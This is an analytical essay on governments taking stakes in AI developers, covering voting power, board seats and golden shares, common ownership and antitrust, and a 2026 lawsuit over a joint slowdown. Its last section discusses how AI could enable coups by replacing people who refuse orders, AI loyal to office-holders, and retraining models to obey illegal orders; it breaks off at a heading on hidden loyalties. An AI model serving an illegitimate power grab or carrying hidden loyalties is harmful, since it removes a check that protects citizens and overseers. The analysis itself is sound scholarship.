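A government that owned 5 per cent of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 2.5 per cent of the votes on most matters (5 per cent of 49.9 per cent). The founders' share alone has 20 times as many votes.

The result is somewhat higher if the government owns 5 per cent of the whole company, all in Class A. Amazon and Google own about 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, mostly in Class N, and the Public Benefit Fund owns another 5 per cent, which leaves at most 66.6 per cent in Class A. The government would then own 5 / 66.6, or 7.5 per cent, of the voting shares and cast about 3.7 per cent of the votes. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If they all vote alike, they have close to 60 per cent of the votes, by a rough calculation from the number of shares in issue.

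The government's voting weight could double if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, because its votes would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A government holding 5 per cent of Class A would then decide 5 per cent of all votes. But every other Class A shareholder would gain in the same proportion, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

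A 5 per cent stake in SpaceX would carry less voting power. The percentages in its May filing imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. A government that held 5 per cent of all shares, entirely in Class A, would have had about 1 per cent of the votes.

Special rights would give a government much more. The table compares them at a company with Anthropic's voting rules and seven directors.

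| Right | Weight in decisions | Could it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of Class A | 2.5% of most shareholder votes | No, because shareholders do not vote on releases |
| One board seat | One of seven votes on the board | Only with three other directors |
| Golden share | A veto over the decisions listed in the charter | Yes, if the list includes releases |
| Contractual veto | A veto over the decisions listed in a contract | Yes, if the contract covers releases |

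A golden share and a contractual veto differ mainly in what happens if the company ignores them. A court can treat an act that violates the charter as void, but it may award only damages for a breach of contract, and damages would help little once millions of people were using the model. A contract is easier to obtain, though, because the board can sign one, whereas changing Anthropic's charter requires the founders' votes. Delaware confirmed in 2024 that a company may promise a shareholder not to act without the shareholder's approval, after a court had struck down a broad set of such promises.

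Both vetoes can only block decisions. A minister could stop a release but could not use the veto to order more testing, hire safety staff or force the company to launch a model that the military wanted. The company might still agree to such requests to avoid a veto on something else. US Steel, for instance, dropped its plan for the Granite City plant before the government formally used its golden share.

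### Directors' duties

Under Delaware law, a director nominated by the government owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, rather than to the government alone. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put another interest first. An official on Anthropic's board could argue for delaying a dangerous model to protect the public, since the company's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. But the official could not properly vote for delay to help a rival that the administration preferred.

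Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its public purpose might lead some investors to value the shares less. In practice the duty gives the board wide discretion. The law protects a balancing decision made by informed directors with no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Anthropic's board would therefore probably win in court whether it delayed a model for three months at great expense or released it after an honest discussion of the risks. OpenAI's directors have less freedom because they are not allowed to weigh revenue against safety.

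Directors are more likely to be held liable if they never look at the risks. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to monitor the safety of its aircraft. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The comptroller of New York State was one of the lead plaintiffs, acting for the state's pension fund.

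The Boeing case is good evidence that a public shareholder with a small stake and no special rights can do something useful. But the remedy comes late. The fund sued after the crashes, and the directors themselves paid nothing. Suing may be harder at SpaceX, because it is a Texas company and Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3 per cent of the shares before bringing such a suit. A government with 5 per cent would be one of the few shareholders that could meet this threshold.

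### A model that fails its safety tests

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and tests show that it helps inexperienced users break into company networks. The safety staff want three months to fix this, but the sales staff expect a competitor to launch a similar model in that time. If the delay cut Anthropic's share price by 2 per cent, a government with a 5 per cent stake, the same as the Public Benefit Fund's, would lose about $1.4 billion at the 24 November price.

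No law requires a shareholder vote on whether to release a model, and managers usually decide under the company's own safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay, examined who could say "not yet" to a further training run at Anthropic. It considered the company's scaling policy, customers, computing suppliers, public shareholders and trust, and found all but the trust too weak to rely on. A release differs from a training run, but the same people would have to stop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive takes the matter to the board, where the safety and risk committee considers it first. In October this committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who was a White House official under Trump.

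If the government is a passive shareholder, it probably learns of the problem from the news. The board decides whether to release the model by a majority of its seven members. The government has no say in the decision, though its shares may gain or lose value as a result. It could later ask to inspect the minutes if it showed a proper purpose, such as suspected mismanagement, but by then the company would already have released the model or decided not to.

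Voting shares would give the government little influence. At the next annual meeting, it could oppose directors up for election or support a proposal to publish test results, but the founders could outvote it. A board seat would matter much more, because the government's director would see the results while there was time to act. That director would have one vote in seven, which would decide a matter only if the other six directors split evenly.

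An owner that is also the regulator could delay the model without a vote. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a letter in June, when the government owned no shares. With shares and a board seat, officials could say what they want in board meetings, and the other directors would find it harder to resist a colleague whose employer can stop exports than one who only has a vote. Commercial shareholders sometimes combine roles too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Broadcom could use those ties to put pressure on Anthropic, but it doesn't have the government's power to set the rules Anthropic must follow.

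The state's preference is harder to predict. Officials who test models would ask for the three months. Those who manage the shares would see a $1.4 billion loss, which is small for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year, but not for a fund manager whose job depends on returns or a politician who has promised voters a dividend. The Pentagon may want the model immediately, because military hackers could use the same ability to break into networks that worries the testers.

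An uncomfortable compromise between these interests would be to hold the model back from the public but give it to the armed forces immediately. Criminals would not get it, the company would still have one large customer, and the fund would lose less from the delay. But the state would have sole use of a powerful tool that few outsiders knew existed. A regulator could reach the same bargain, and officials already have early access to some models, but an owner could propose it in a confidential board meeting and present it as good for the shareholders.

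### What governments did with their shares in 2008 and 2009

The American rescues during the financial crisis remain the best evidence of how Washington behaves as a large shareholder. The government deliberately used few of its votes. After the Treasury received about 60 per cent of General Motors in 2009, it announced that it would vote only on the choice of directors and on major events such as mergers, and would let managers run the company. It sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion.

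The government's largest intervention at GM came before it owned the shares. In March 2009, Obama's car-industry task force made the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign as a condition of further loans. GM was close to bankruptcy and could not refuse. The government's power came from GM's need for money, much as Anthropic's quick obedience in June came from the threat of prosecution.

In March 2009 the insurer AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to the division whose trades had nearly destroyed it, even though a trust acting for the Treasury had nearly 80 per cent of the votes. AIG had promised the bonuses in contracts before the government rescued it, and its new owner could not simply cancel them. An AI developer's existing contracts with customers and cloud companies would limit a new state owner in the same way.

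Politicians did interfere with GM, but mostly without using the Treasury's shares. Barney Frank, a powerful congressman from Massachusetts, spoke to GM's chief executive in June 2009, and GM agreed to keep a parts warehouse in his district open for longer. In December Congress gave dealers the right to take GM to arbitration for dropping them. Both cases concerned local jobs and businesses. The warehouse was a small favour, and it is hard to say how many others went unreported.

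The GM case gives little support to the idea that state ownership makes a company safer. Some GM engineers had known for years that an ignition switch in certain small cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury had sold its last shares, and the defect caused at least 124 deaths. The federal road-safety agency had twice considered investigating and decided not to. Nobody has shown that the Treasury knew of the defect or that the agency went easy on GM because of the shares. But for more than four years the government was both GM's regulator and its largest shareholder, and owning the shares did not help it expose the defect, since a hands-off owner learns only what managers choose to report.

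### Research on state shareholders

In *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder* (2011), Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock examined whether small shareholders could defend themselves when the government controls their company. Delaware law normally lets them challenge a controlling shareholder that uses the company for its own purposes, and a court can require the controller to prove that a deal was fair. Kahan and Rock studied companies the US government had rescued, including AIG, GM and Citigroup, and concluded that federal law and the government's immunity from many lawsuits displaced most of these protections and replaced them with very little.

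The article is a legal analysis of six rescued companies, so it shows what abuses the law would allow a government to commit, not how often governments commit them. It also concerns owners with control, so it applies directly to the Sanders bill, which would give the state half the votes, and much less to a 5 per cent stake. Since 2025 Delaware has not treated anyone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder. A state with a small stake and broad regulatory power may have more influence over a board than any private investor with 30 per cent, yet the rules on controlling shareholders would not apply to it.

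*Investing with the Government*, by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu (2024), reports an experiment on what companies expect from a state investor. The researchers worked with a leading service provider to the Chinese venture capital and private equity industry to survey both the firms that manage funds and the investors who supply the money, which together accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets. Each firm rated invented investors whose characteristics, including ties to the government, the researchers had assigned at random. The firms knew that the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings would help match them with real investors.

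Because government ties were randomly assigned to the profiles, a difference in ratings shows the effect of those ties and not of, say, a larger fund. The average private firm preferred investors without government ties. This preference was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among government-owned firms. Answers to further questions suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions.

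The result fits DeepSeek, which had plenty of willing investors and gave the state's AI fund a stake of less than half a per cent. It also suggests that the strongest developers will refuse a state shareholder with real powers, while weaker ones will accept. But the "firms" in the experiment are investment fund managers, not AI developers. They rated investors they had not yet worked with, so the study measures fear of interference rather than actual interference. Firms that dislike state investors may still accept them, because state-affiliated investors now supply most of the capital in this market. American developers might also expect different treatment from a government they can sue.

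### Restraint or politics

The best argument for a public owner is that a government has to deal with the harm a model does to people outside the company, so it has reason to demand more caution than private shareholders would. An investor with 5 per cent of Anthropic can lose at most about $69 billion, however great that harm is. A government could also stand up to the founders. At SpaceX nobody can dismiss Musk against his will, and at Anthropic the founders, with the staff, can apparently overrule the body that is supposed to check them. An outside director with access to test results would add real oversight at either company.

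*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) compared listed companies in 44 countries and found that state-owned ones did more about environmental problems, particularly in the energy industry. States may own different sorts of companies to begin with, which could explain the difference. Still, the finding weakens the common assumption that a state owner cares only about money and jobs.

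A study of legal compliance found the opposite. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared government-owned and privately owned American facilities such as power plants and water utilities. The government-owned ones broke clean-air and drinking-water rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Most belonged entirely to local governments, which is very different from a federal minority stake in Anthropic. But the finding is still relevant when an owner is also the regulator. If officials hesitate to punish a town's water utility, they may also hesitate to restrain a company that voters have been told will make them rich.

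Critics of state ownership also fear that politicians would use a board seat for their own ends, as when they ask a steelmaker to keep a factory open. At an AI developer, they could try to influence how a chatbot answers questions about an election, which agencies get a new model first, or whether the company keeps a contract term that the military dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the last of these is plausible. A government director could make such requests in private, and the company might find it easier to agree than to explain its refusal to a regulator.

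Owning shares adds little to a state's reasons for restraining an AI company, because a dangerous model would harm the state either way. It also gives the state a financial reason not to restrain the company. An outside government lacks early knowledge of what the company has found and a way to object in time, and 2.5 per cent of the votes provides neither. A board seat or a narrow veto over releases would provide both without any claim on profits, but it would also give officials more power to misuse. On the evidence so far, a small holding of ordinary shares would do little to restrain Anthropic's founders or politicise the company. The risk of political interference comes mostly from the special rights and regulatory powers that a government might use alongside its shares.

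## Effects on competition between AI developers

A government that owns part of one developer gains when that company takes business from its rivals. If it instead owns an equal share of every developer, it gains nothing from such a shift and may prefer that they compete less.

### A stake in one developer

Suppose the US government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and had to choose between OpenAI and a rival for a contract worth $1 billion a year. If OpenAI won and made a profit of $200 million on it, the government's share would be $10 million, or 1 per cent of the contract price. Any noticeable difference in quality between the two companies should outweigh that.

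At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth about 36 times the revenue it expects in 2026. If investors valued the new contract at the same multiple, it would add $36 billion to the company's value and $1.8 billion to the state's stake, which is more than the government would pay for a year's service. Investors would probably put a lower multiple on revenue that depends on political favour, and the government would not realise the gain until it sold its stake. Politicians can still claim credit for an unrealised gain. Axios reported that President Trump pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker".

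Officials could also favour their own company with an early export licence, federal land for a data centre or a lenient interpretation of the antitrust laws. A rival that loses a bid for an American contract can protest to an independent agency or a court, but one that waits longer than its competitor for an export licence has almost no such remedy. American Action Forum adds that a company could use the government's seat on its board to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

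Chinese manufacturing offers some evidence on how a state treats companies it owns. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai et al., 2015) used official records on medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. In 2007, 25 per cent of the state-owned companies received subsidies, compared with 12 per cent of private domestic ones. The state-owned companies also paid much less interest relative to their short-term debts, but they did not get tax breaks more often. Part of the gap may exist because state-owned companies cluster in industries that the government would support anyway. The state's stakes in these companies were also far larger than 5 per cent.

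Officials can favour one AI developer over another even when the government owns no stake in either. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reported that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract in early 2026 and OpenAI took it up. The government owned shares in neither company. A stake in OpenAI would have added a financial reason to the ones officials already had, and would have made it harder for them to show that the choice was fair.

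### A stake in every developer

OpenAI has suggested that its rivals donate stakes matching its own. If the state owned 5 per cent of each developer, the value of its portfolio would not depend on which of them won a contract, which would remove one motive for favouritism. The arrangement would also create common ownership, in which one investor holds shares in several competing companies. When a company cuts its price to win customers, its rival usually loses more than the company gains, because prices fall across the market. An investor who holds shares in both is then worse off.

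Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent. Two companies with half the market each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The modified index (MHHI) adds the effect of shared owners. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2015), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, set out the version that most of the later debate uses:

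MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

- j and k each stand for a company in the market, and the two outer sums run over every pair, including each company paired with itself.
- sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of companies j and k, in per cent.
- i stands for an owner, and the inner sums run over all owners.
- βᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j's profits that belongs to owner i, and βᵢₖ is the same owner's fraction of company k's profits.
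- γᵢⱼ is owner i's fraction of the control of company j, usually measured by votes.

The ratio is the weight that company j's managers put on a dollar of company k's profit, compared with a dollar of j's own profit. The formula assumes that managers serve their owners in proportion to the owners' control. When j and k are the same company, the ratio is 1, and these terms add up to the ordinary HHI. The remaining terms add up to the extra concentration from common ownership, often called the MHHI delta.

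Suppose two developers each have half the market, and a state owns 5 per cent of both, with ordinary votes. A different private owner holds the other 95 per cent of each. The numerator is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, since only the state owns part of both. The denominator is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. The weight is about 0.0028, so managers would value a dollar of their rival's profit at about a quarter of a cent. The added concentration is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.0028, or about 14 points.

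If the other 95 per cent is instead spread over so many small holders that each one's fraction is close to zero, their squares add almost nothing to the denominator, which falls to about 0.0025. The weight becomes about 1 and the added concentration about 5,000, the same as if the two companies had merged.

| Who owns the other 95% of each company | State's shares | Weight on the rival's profit | Added concentration | MHHI |
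|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, different in each company | Voting | 0.003 | 14 | 5,014 |
| Ten equal owners, different in each | Voting | 0.027 | 135 | 5,135 |
| A thousand equal owners, different in each | Voting | 0.73 | 3,674 | 8,674 |
| Countless tiny holders, different in each | Voting | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Any of the above | Non-voting | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The state holds 5 per cent in every row, yet the result ranges from zero to the level of a full monopoly. In the row with countless tiny holders, a state stake of 1 per cent would also give 5,000 points, though few people believe that such a small shareholder can make two companies behave like one.

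The extreme result comes from the assumption about control. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) points out that a minority holder may have no real influence over managers, and that directors also owe duties to shareholders who own no part of the rival. The paper also objects to studies that compare the index with prices. Costs and demand affect both market shares and prices, so the index can change for reasons unrelated to ownership.

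The zero for non-voting shares is as doubtful as the 5,000. Google, itself a developer, owns non-voting shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, yet the formula treats Google as having no influence. It would treat a state with non-voting shares the same way, even though that state might also decide when both companies can release their models.

For the American developers, a 5 per cent state stake would produce a result close to the low figure. Anthropic's founders own roughly 13 per cent of the company and have close to 60 per cent of the votes if they agree. With the founders holding so many votes, a state with 5 per cent of each developer would lead Anthropic's managers to value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at about 2 cents. At OpenAI the foundation appoints the directors, so the state's stake would give it no influence over them. The Sanders bill would have a much larger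 effect because it would give one commission half the votes at each company. If a single private owner held the other half of each company, managers would value a dollar of a rival's profit at 50 cents, and the added concentration would be 2,500 points.

Index funds legally own parts of nearly all listed competitors, so American Action Forum goes too far in calling common ownership "generally illegal under federal law". The Clayton Act does, however, forbid one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum reasonably asks how anyone could enforce this when every state director must pursue the same goals. Suing the government might also fail, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was outside the antitrust laws.

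### What airline fares show about common owners

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from American airlines. In the 2017 version of *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu treated each route between two airports as a separate market and examined whether fares rose when the airlines flying it came to share more of their owners, mostly large fund managers such as BlackRock. They found that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners. According to the 2015 version, common ownership added about 2,200 points to the average route's concentration index by 2013. Under the merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed harm when a merger added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

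Certain investors might also buy into airlines because fares are about to rise. To address this, the study used a deal that had little to do with airlines, BlackRock's 2009 purchase of its rival Barclays Global Investors. It compared routes where combining the two firms' portfolios created more shared ownership with routes where it created less. This test implied that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 per cent in total, and that the purchase alone raised them by about half a per cent.

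Kennedy and colleagues later studied the same industry and reached the opposite conclusion. They replaced the concentration index with the ownership weights themselves and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Using a model of how airlines set prices, they also rejected the hypothesis that managers weigh owners by their votes, but could not reject the hypothesis that common owners have no influence. A trade body for fund managers paid for the research but had no input into the analysis.

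Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested whether ownership or market shares explained the index's link to fares. The index still tracked fares when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership, but not when they combined real ownership with made-up market shares. They concluded that market shares had produced the original result.

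Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022) that this test did not actually hold market shares fixed. If one of two equal airlines left a route, the test set its share to zero but left the other at 50 per cent, so the shares added up to only half the market. Once they corrected this, changes in ownership did predict changes in fares, and more strongly than in their original analysis.

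That is a good answer to the made-up shares, but it does not settle how much influence a small shareholder has. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, suggested that common owners may do harm simply by failing to push managers to compete. Managers prefer to avoid hard competition, and an investor with shares in every competitor has little reason to press them. That mechanism fits fund managers better than frontier AI, where founders with most of the votes run several of the companies and seem to compete without being pushed.

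The airline percentages can't be applied to AI. Researchers could compare thousands of airline routes with similar seats and published fares, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they compete on what their models can do and how soon they release them. A state that owns shares in AI developers may also have the power to license them, which BlackRock doesn't have over the airlines it invests in.

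A state has wider interests than an investor in one industry. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives found that air fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries, presumably because owners of other businesses want cheap travel. The US government taxes nearly every company that buys AI. If a profitable customer pays one dollar more for a loss-making developer's service, the Treasury loses 21 cents of the customer's corporate tax and gains 5 cents through a 5 per cent stake in the developer. On these figures, the government should want lower AI prices. If it held half the shares, it would gain 50 cents and should want higher prices. An official who manages only the shares would count only the gain, whatever the size of the stake.

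### Support spread across competitors

Aghion's study is also relevant to whether governments should back one company or many. It mainly examines productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The researchers measured how evenly each city spread its subsidies across the companies in an industry. For each company, they excluded its own subsidy from this measure, so that a large grant to a successful company could not create a link between evenly spread subsidies and productivity.

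Moving from fully concentrated to fully dispersed subsidies was associated with productivity about 3.9 percentage points higher. The figure was 8.6 to 10.3 points for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 for cheap loans. These are differences between extremes, so realistic policy changes would have smaller effects. The effect of spreading subsidies was about three times as large when the measure gave more weight to young companies, but did not increase when it gave more weight to large ones. Tariffs, which shield all domestic producers from foreign competition, did not help, and in some estimates were associated with lower productivity in the more competitive industries.

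Aghion and colleagues argue that companies left alone tend to choose different products to avoid competing with one another. If support draws several of them into the same field, they have to innovate to get ahead. A tax holiday for just one company does not draw the others into that field.

The direction of the effect should apply to AI more than its size. The finding concerns factories that were mostly lowering the cost of existing goods in industries with many producers. It does not cover equity, and the main analysis excluded companies with majority state ownership. Frontier models also have very high fixed costs. Ten small textile mills can all improve their looms, but ten AI companies that each have a tenth of the necessary computing power might produce no frontier model. Spreading support therefore makes sense only among developers that can each reach a useful scale.

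China's state investors have backed more than one AI developer, although the term "national champion" suggests a single favored company. They have invested in both Zhipu and DeepSeek, which compete with each other and with Moonshot and MiniMax. No one knows how Chinese AI would have developed if Beijing had put everything into one company, but Chinese developers have faced pressure to improve.

### New developers and size thresholds

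New companies can still enter the field if they have rich backers. Jeff Bezos's Prometheus, which is building software to automate the design and manufacture of complex systems, raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation, according to Cravath (2026). That is only a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March, and Prometheus has a narrower aim.

A state that owns shares in today's leading developers loses money when a newcomer takes their customers. Officials could protect that investment without blocking newcomers outright, by requiring expensive safety tests that a large company can easily afford, or by giving federal computing power only to companies with a record of government work. Some of these rules would have good justifications, which makes a protective motive difficult to prove.

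A sharp size threshold can discourage young companies from growing, even though it is meant to spare them. Under the Sanders bill, a company would owe the state half its shares once its AI receipts passed $200 million a year. A start-up with receipts of $199 million might be worth $4 billion. If its receipts grew just past the threshold, its owners would keep only half the company and lose about $2 billion. At the same ratio of value to receipts, they would recover that loss only when receipts reached about $400 million. Between $200 million and $400 million, they would have reason to turn customers away or split the business in two.

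A threshold that exempts small companies gives them an advantage in hiring, because they can pay staff in shares without issuing an equal number to the Treasury. But investors buy shares in a start-up mostly for what it may become, so they will pay less now if they expect the company to give up half its shares once it succeeds. The exemption would therefore do little for a company trying to challenge OpenAI, though it would help one that meant to stay small.

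A 5 per cent stake in a few named companies would do less damage, since newcomers would not have to give up any shares. But they would be competing against companies whose success benefits the government, and might conclude that they should offer it shares as well.

### Racing and the September lawsuit

Rivalry between developers may be dangerous. A developer that spends three more months on safety tests can lose customers to a competitor that does not, so each may release a model earlier than it would like. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Common ownership could make AI safer if weaker competition made developers more cautious.

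The weight in the MHHI formula shows how much common ownership this would take. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, all of it at its rival's expense, and expects the extra risk of an accident to cost it $1 billion. It will wait only if it values each dollar of its rival's profit at more than 90 cents. If a state owned 5 per cent of each company, and each also had a strong private owner, that value would rise to only a quarter of a cent. To reach 90 cents, the companies would have to be almost merged, and then they would hardly compete on price or quality either. Even a merger might not be enough. If $2 billion of the $10 billion came from new customers, a monopolist would still gain $1 billion by releasing early, and its profits would not reflect the harm to people outside the industry.

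Developers could instead agree to slow down together, but such an agreement could be challenged under antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI progress in favour of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

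The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to "collective restraint", a phrase Huamani quotes from them. They have to prove that an agreement existed, and four executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Subscribers can also hardly have received a worse product within six days. But the companies would struggle to defend an agreement on safety grounds alone. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and held that the antitrust laws do not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

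Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for one. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument implies. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection or counts as ordinary safety cooperation.

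Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that want both regulation and an exemption are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A pause would give researchers time to test models, but it would also protect the leading companies' position unless newcomers could keep working.

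State ownership would not exempt AI developers from antitrust law. A government shareholder could ask each developer separately to delay its next model, and they might all comply without speaking to one another. But if they agreed among themselves to delay, an official's encouragement would not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, even though they argued that federal officials had known and approved. Congress would have to pass a law permitting the agreement or ordering the delay. The government could also, without owning any shares, set a testing rule for every developer, which would reduce the pressure to rush while leaving them free to compete on price and quality.

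State ownership would slow the race between AI developers only if the state also wanted a slower race. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI are part of a "conspiracy". Owning shares in every developer would have given his administration another reason to keep the developers growing.

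### Champions against foreign rivals

Supporters of national champions think that competition at home matters less than competition with other countries. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, electricity and researchers. If a country divides these among five companies and a foreign rival concentrates them in one, all five may fall behind. A country without a strong developer of its own depends on foreign companies, whose governments can cut off its access.

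Airbus is the usual example of successful state support. European governments combined the efforts of several aircraft makers that were too small to challenge Boeing and supported the result for decades. Airbus now delivers more airliners than Boeing, and the policy gave airlines everywhere a second large supplier. France's nationalisation of the computer manufacturer Bull in 1982 was less successful. The company needed repeated rescues and did not catch up with its American competitors.

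A state-backed champion like Airbus is a better model for Europe or Canada than for the United States. It adds a competitor to the world market where no domestic company can reach the frontier alone. The United States already has several frontier developers that raised their money privately, so choosing one would weaken the others. Competition among them has not ended the country's lead. In China, DeepSeek had no state fund among its shareholders when it built the models that made it famous.

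Concentrating support does not help much when the total is small. If South Korea had given its whole $380 million programme to one team, that team would have received about 3 per cent of what Prometheus raised in a single round. The science ministry's plan to drop teams in stages is a reasonable compromise, because the ministry learns which teams are good before it concentrates the chips on them.

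The argument for a national champion is strongest where money can't buy more computing power. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, so a chip that goes to Moonshot is one that DeepSeek cannot use. If developing a frontier model came to require more chips than any single Chinese developer could obtain, Beijing would have good reason to pool them. It could do so through a shared data centre or by allocating chips, without owning a developer or protecting it from domestic rivals.

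Relying on one company also carries a security risk. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June, American customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could hire another frontier developer. A country with only one frontier developer would have had no domestic replacement in either case.

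## How state and company power could combine into illegitimate control

A president who wants to ignore a court or cancel an election needs thousands of helpers, including soldiers to guard buildings, officials to write orders and pay wages, and technicians to keep communications running. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn a journalist. If AI systems could do this work, the president would need far fewer people, and influence over the companies that build those systems would become a source of political power.

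### People who can refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and the commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

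Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed and imprisoned him, and other units crushed the protest.

Staff at technology companies can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract.

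Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence on other people. They use "coup" broadly, to include an elected leader dismantling the checks on their own power. They warn about AI that openly serves whoever heads an institution, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

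Developers can also train AI to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The University of Oxford noted that the current version, unlike the 2023 one, does not explicitly mention human rights. Leaders who take power gradually do so through many smaller abuses, such as unlawful detentions, and a model that refuses to help with a coup might still help with some of these.

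Refusal by AI also differs from refusal by soldiers because copies of one model will mostly respond alike. A hundred thousand soldiers make up their own minds, so a ruler can't be sure how many will obey. If the developer trained the model well, every copy might refuse an illegal order, which couldn't be guaranteed with any army, but every copy might obey if someone retrains it.

### AI loyal to office-holders

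A ruler could rely on openly loyal AI only if the technology became good enough to replace soldiers, police and officials. The government would have to put it in those jobs, and someone would have to make it obey even the ruler's illegal orders. Judges, legislators and the remaining human soldiers would then have to be too weak or too slow to undo the change.

Evidence supports only the early part of this chain, such as the Pentagon's use of Claude and its demand for "any lawful use" of it. Nobody has shown that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a model that would obey unlawful orders. But it is reasonable to infer that removing a developer's limits weakens a check on such orders, because a model can seldom verify a user's claim that an order is lawful. The idea that AI could replace whole army units or ministries is still speculation.

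Owning shares would help a government most in changing whom the model obeys. A government that appointed directors could support executives who were willing to remove the model's limits and replace those who objected, which a passive shareholder could not do. But a government can also act more directly by buying a customised model, refusing to deal with a developer that insists on limits, or retraining a model whose weights are public.

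### Hidden loyalties

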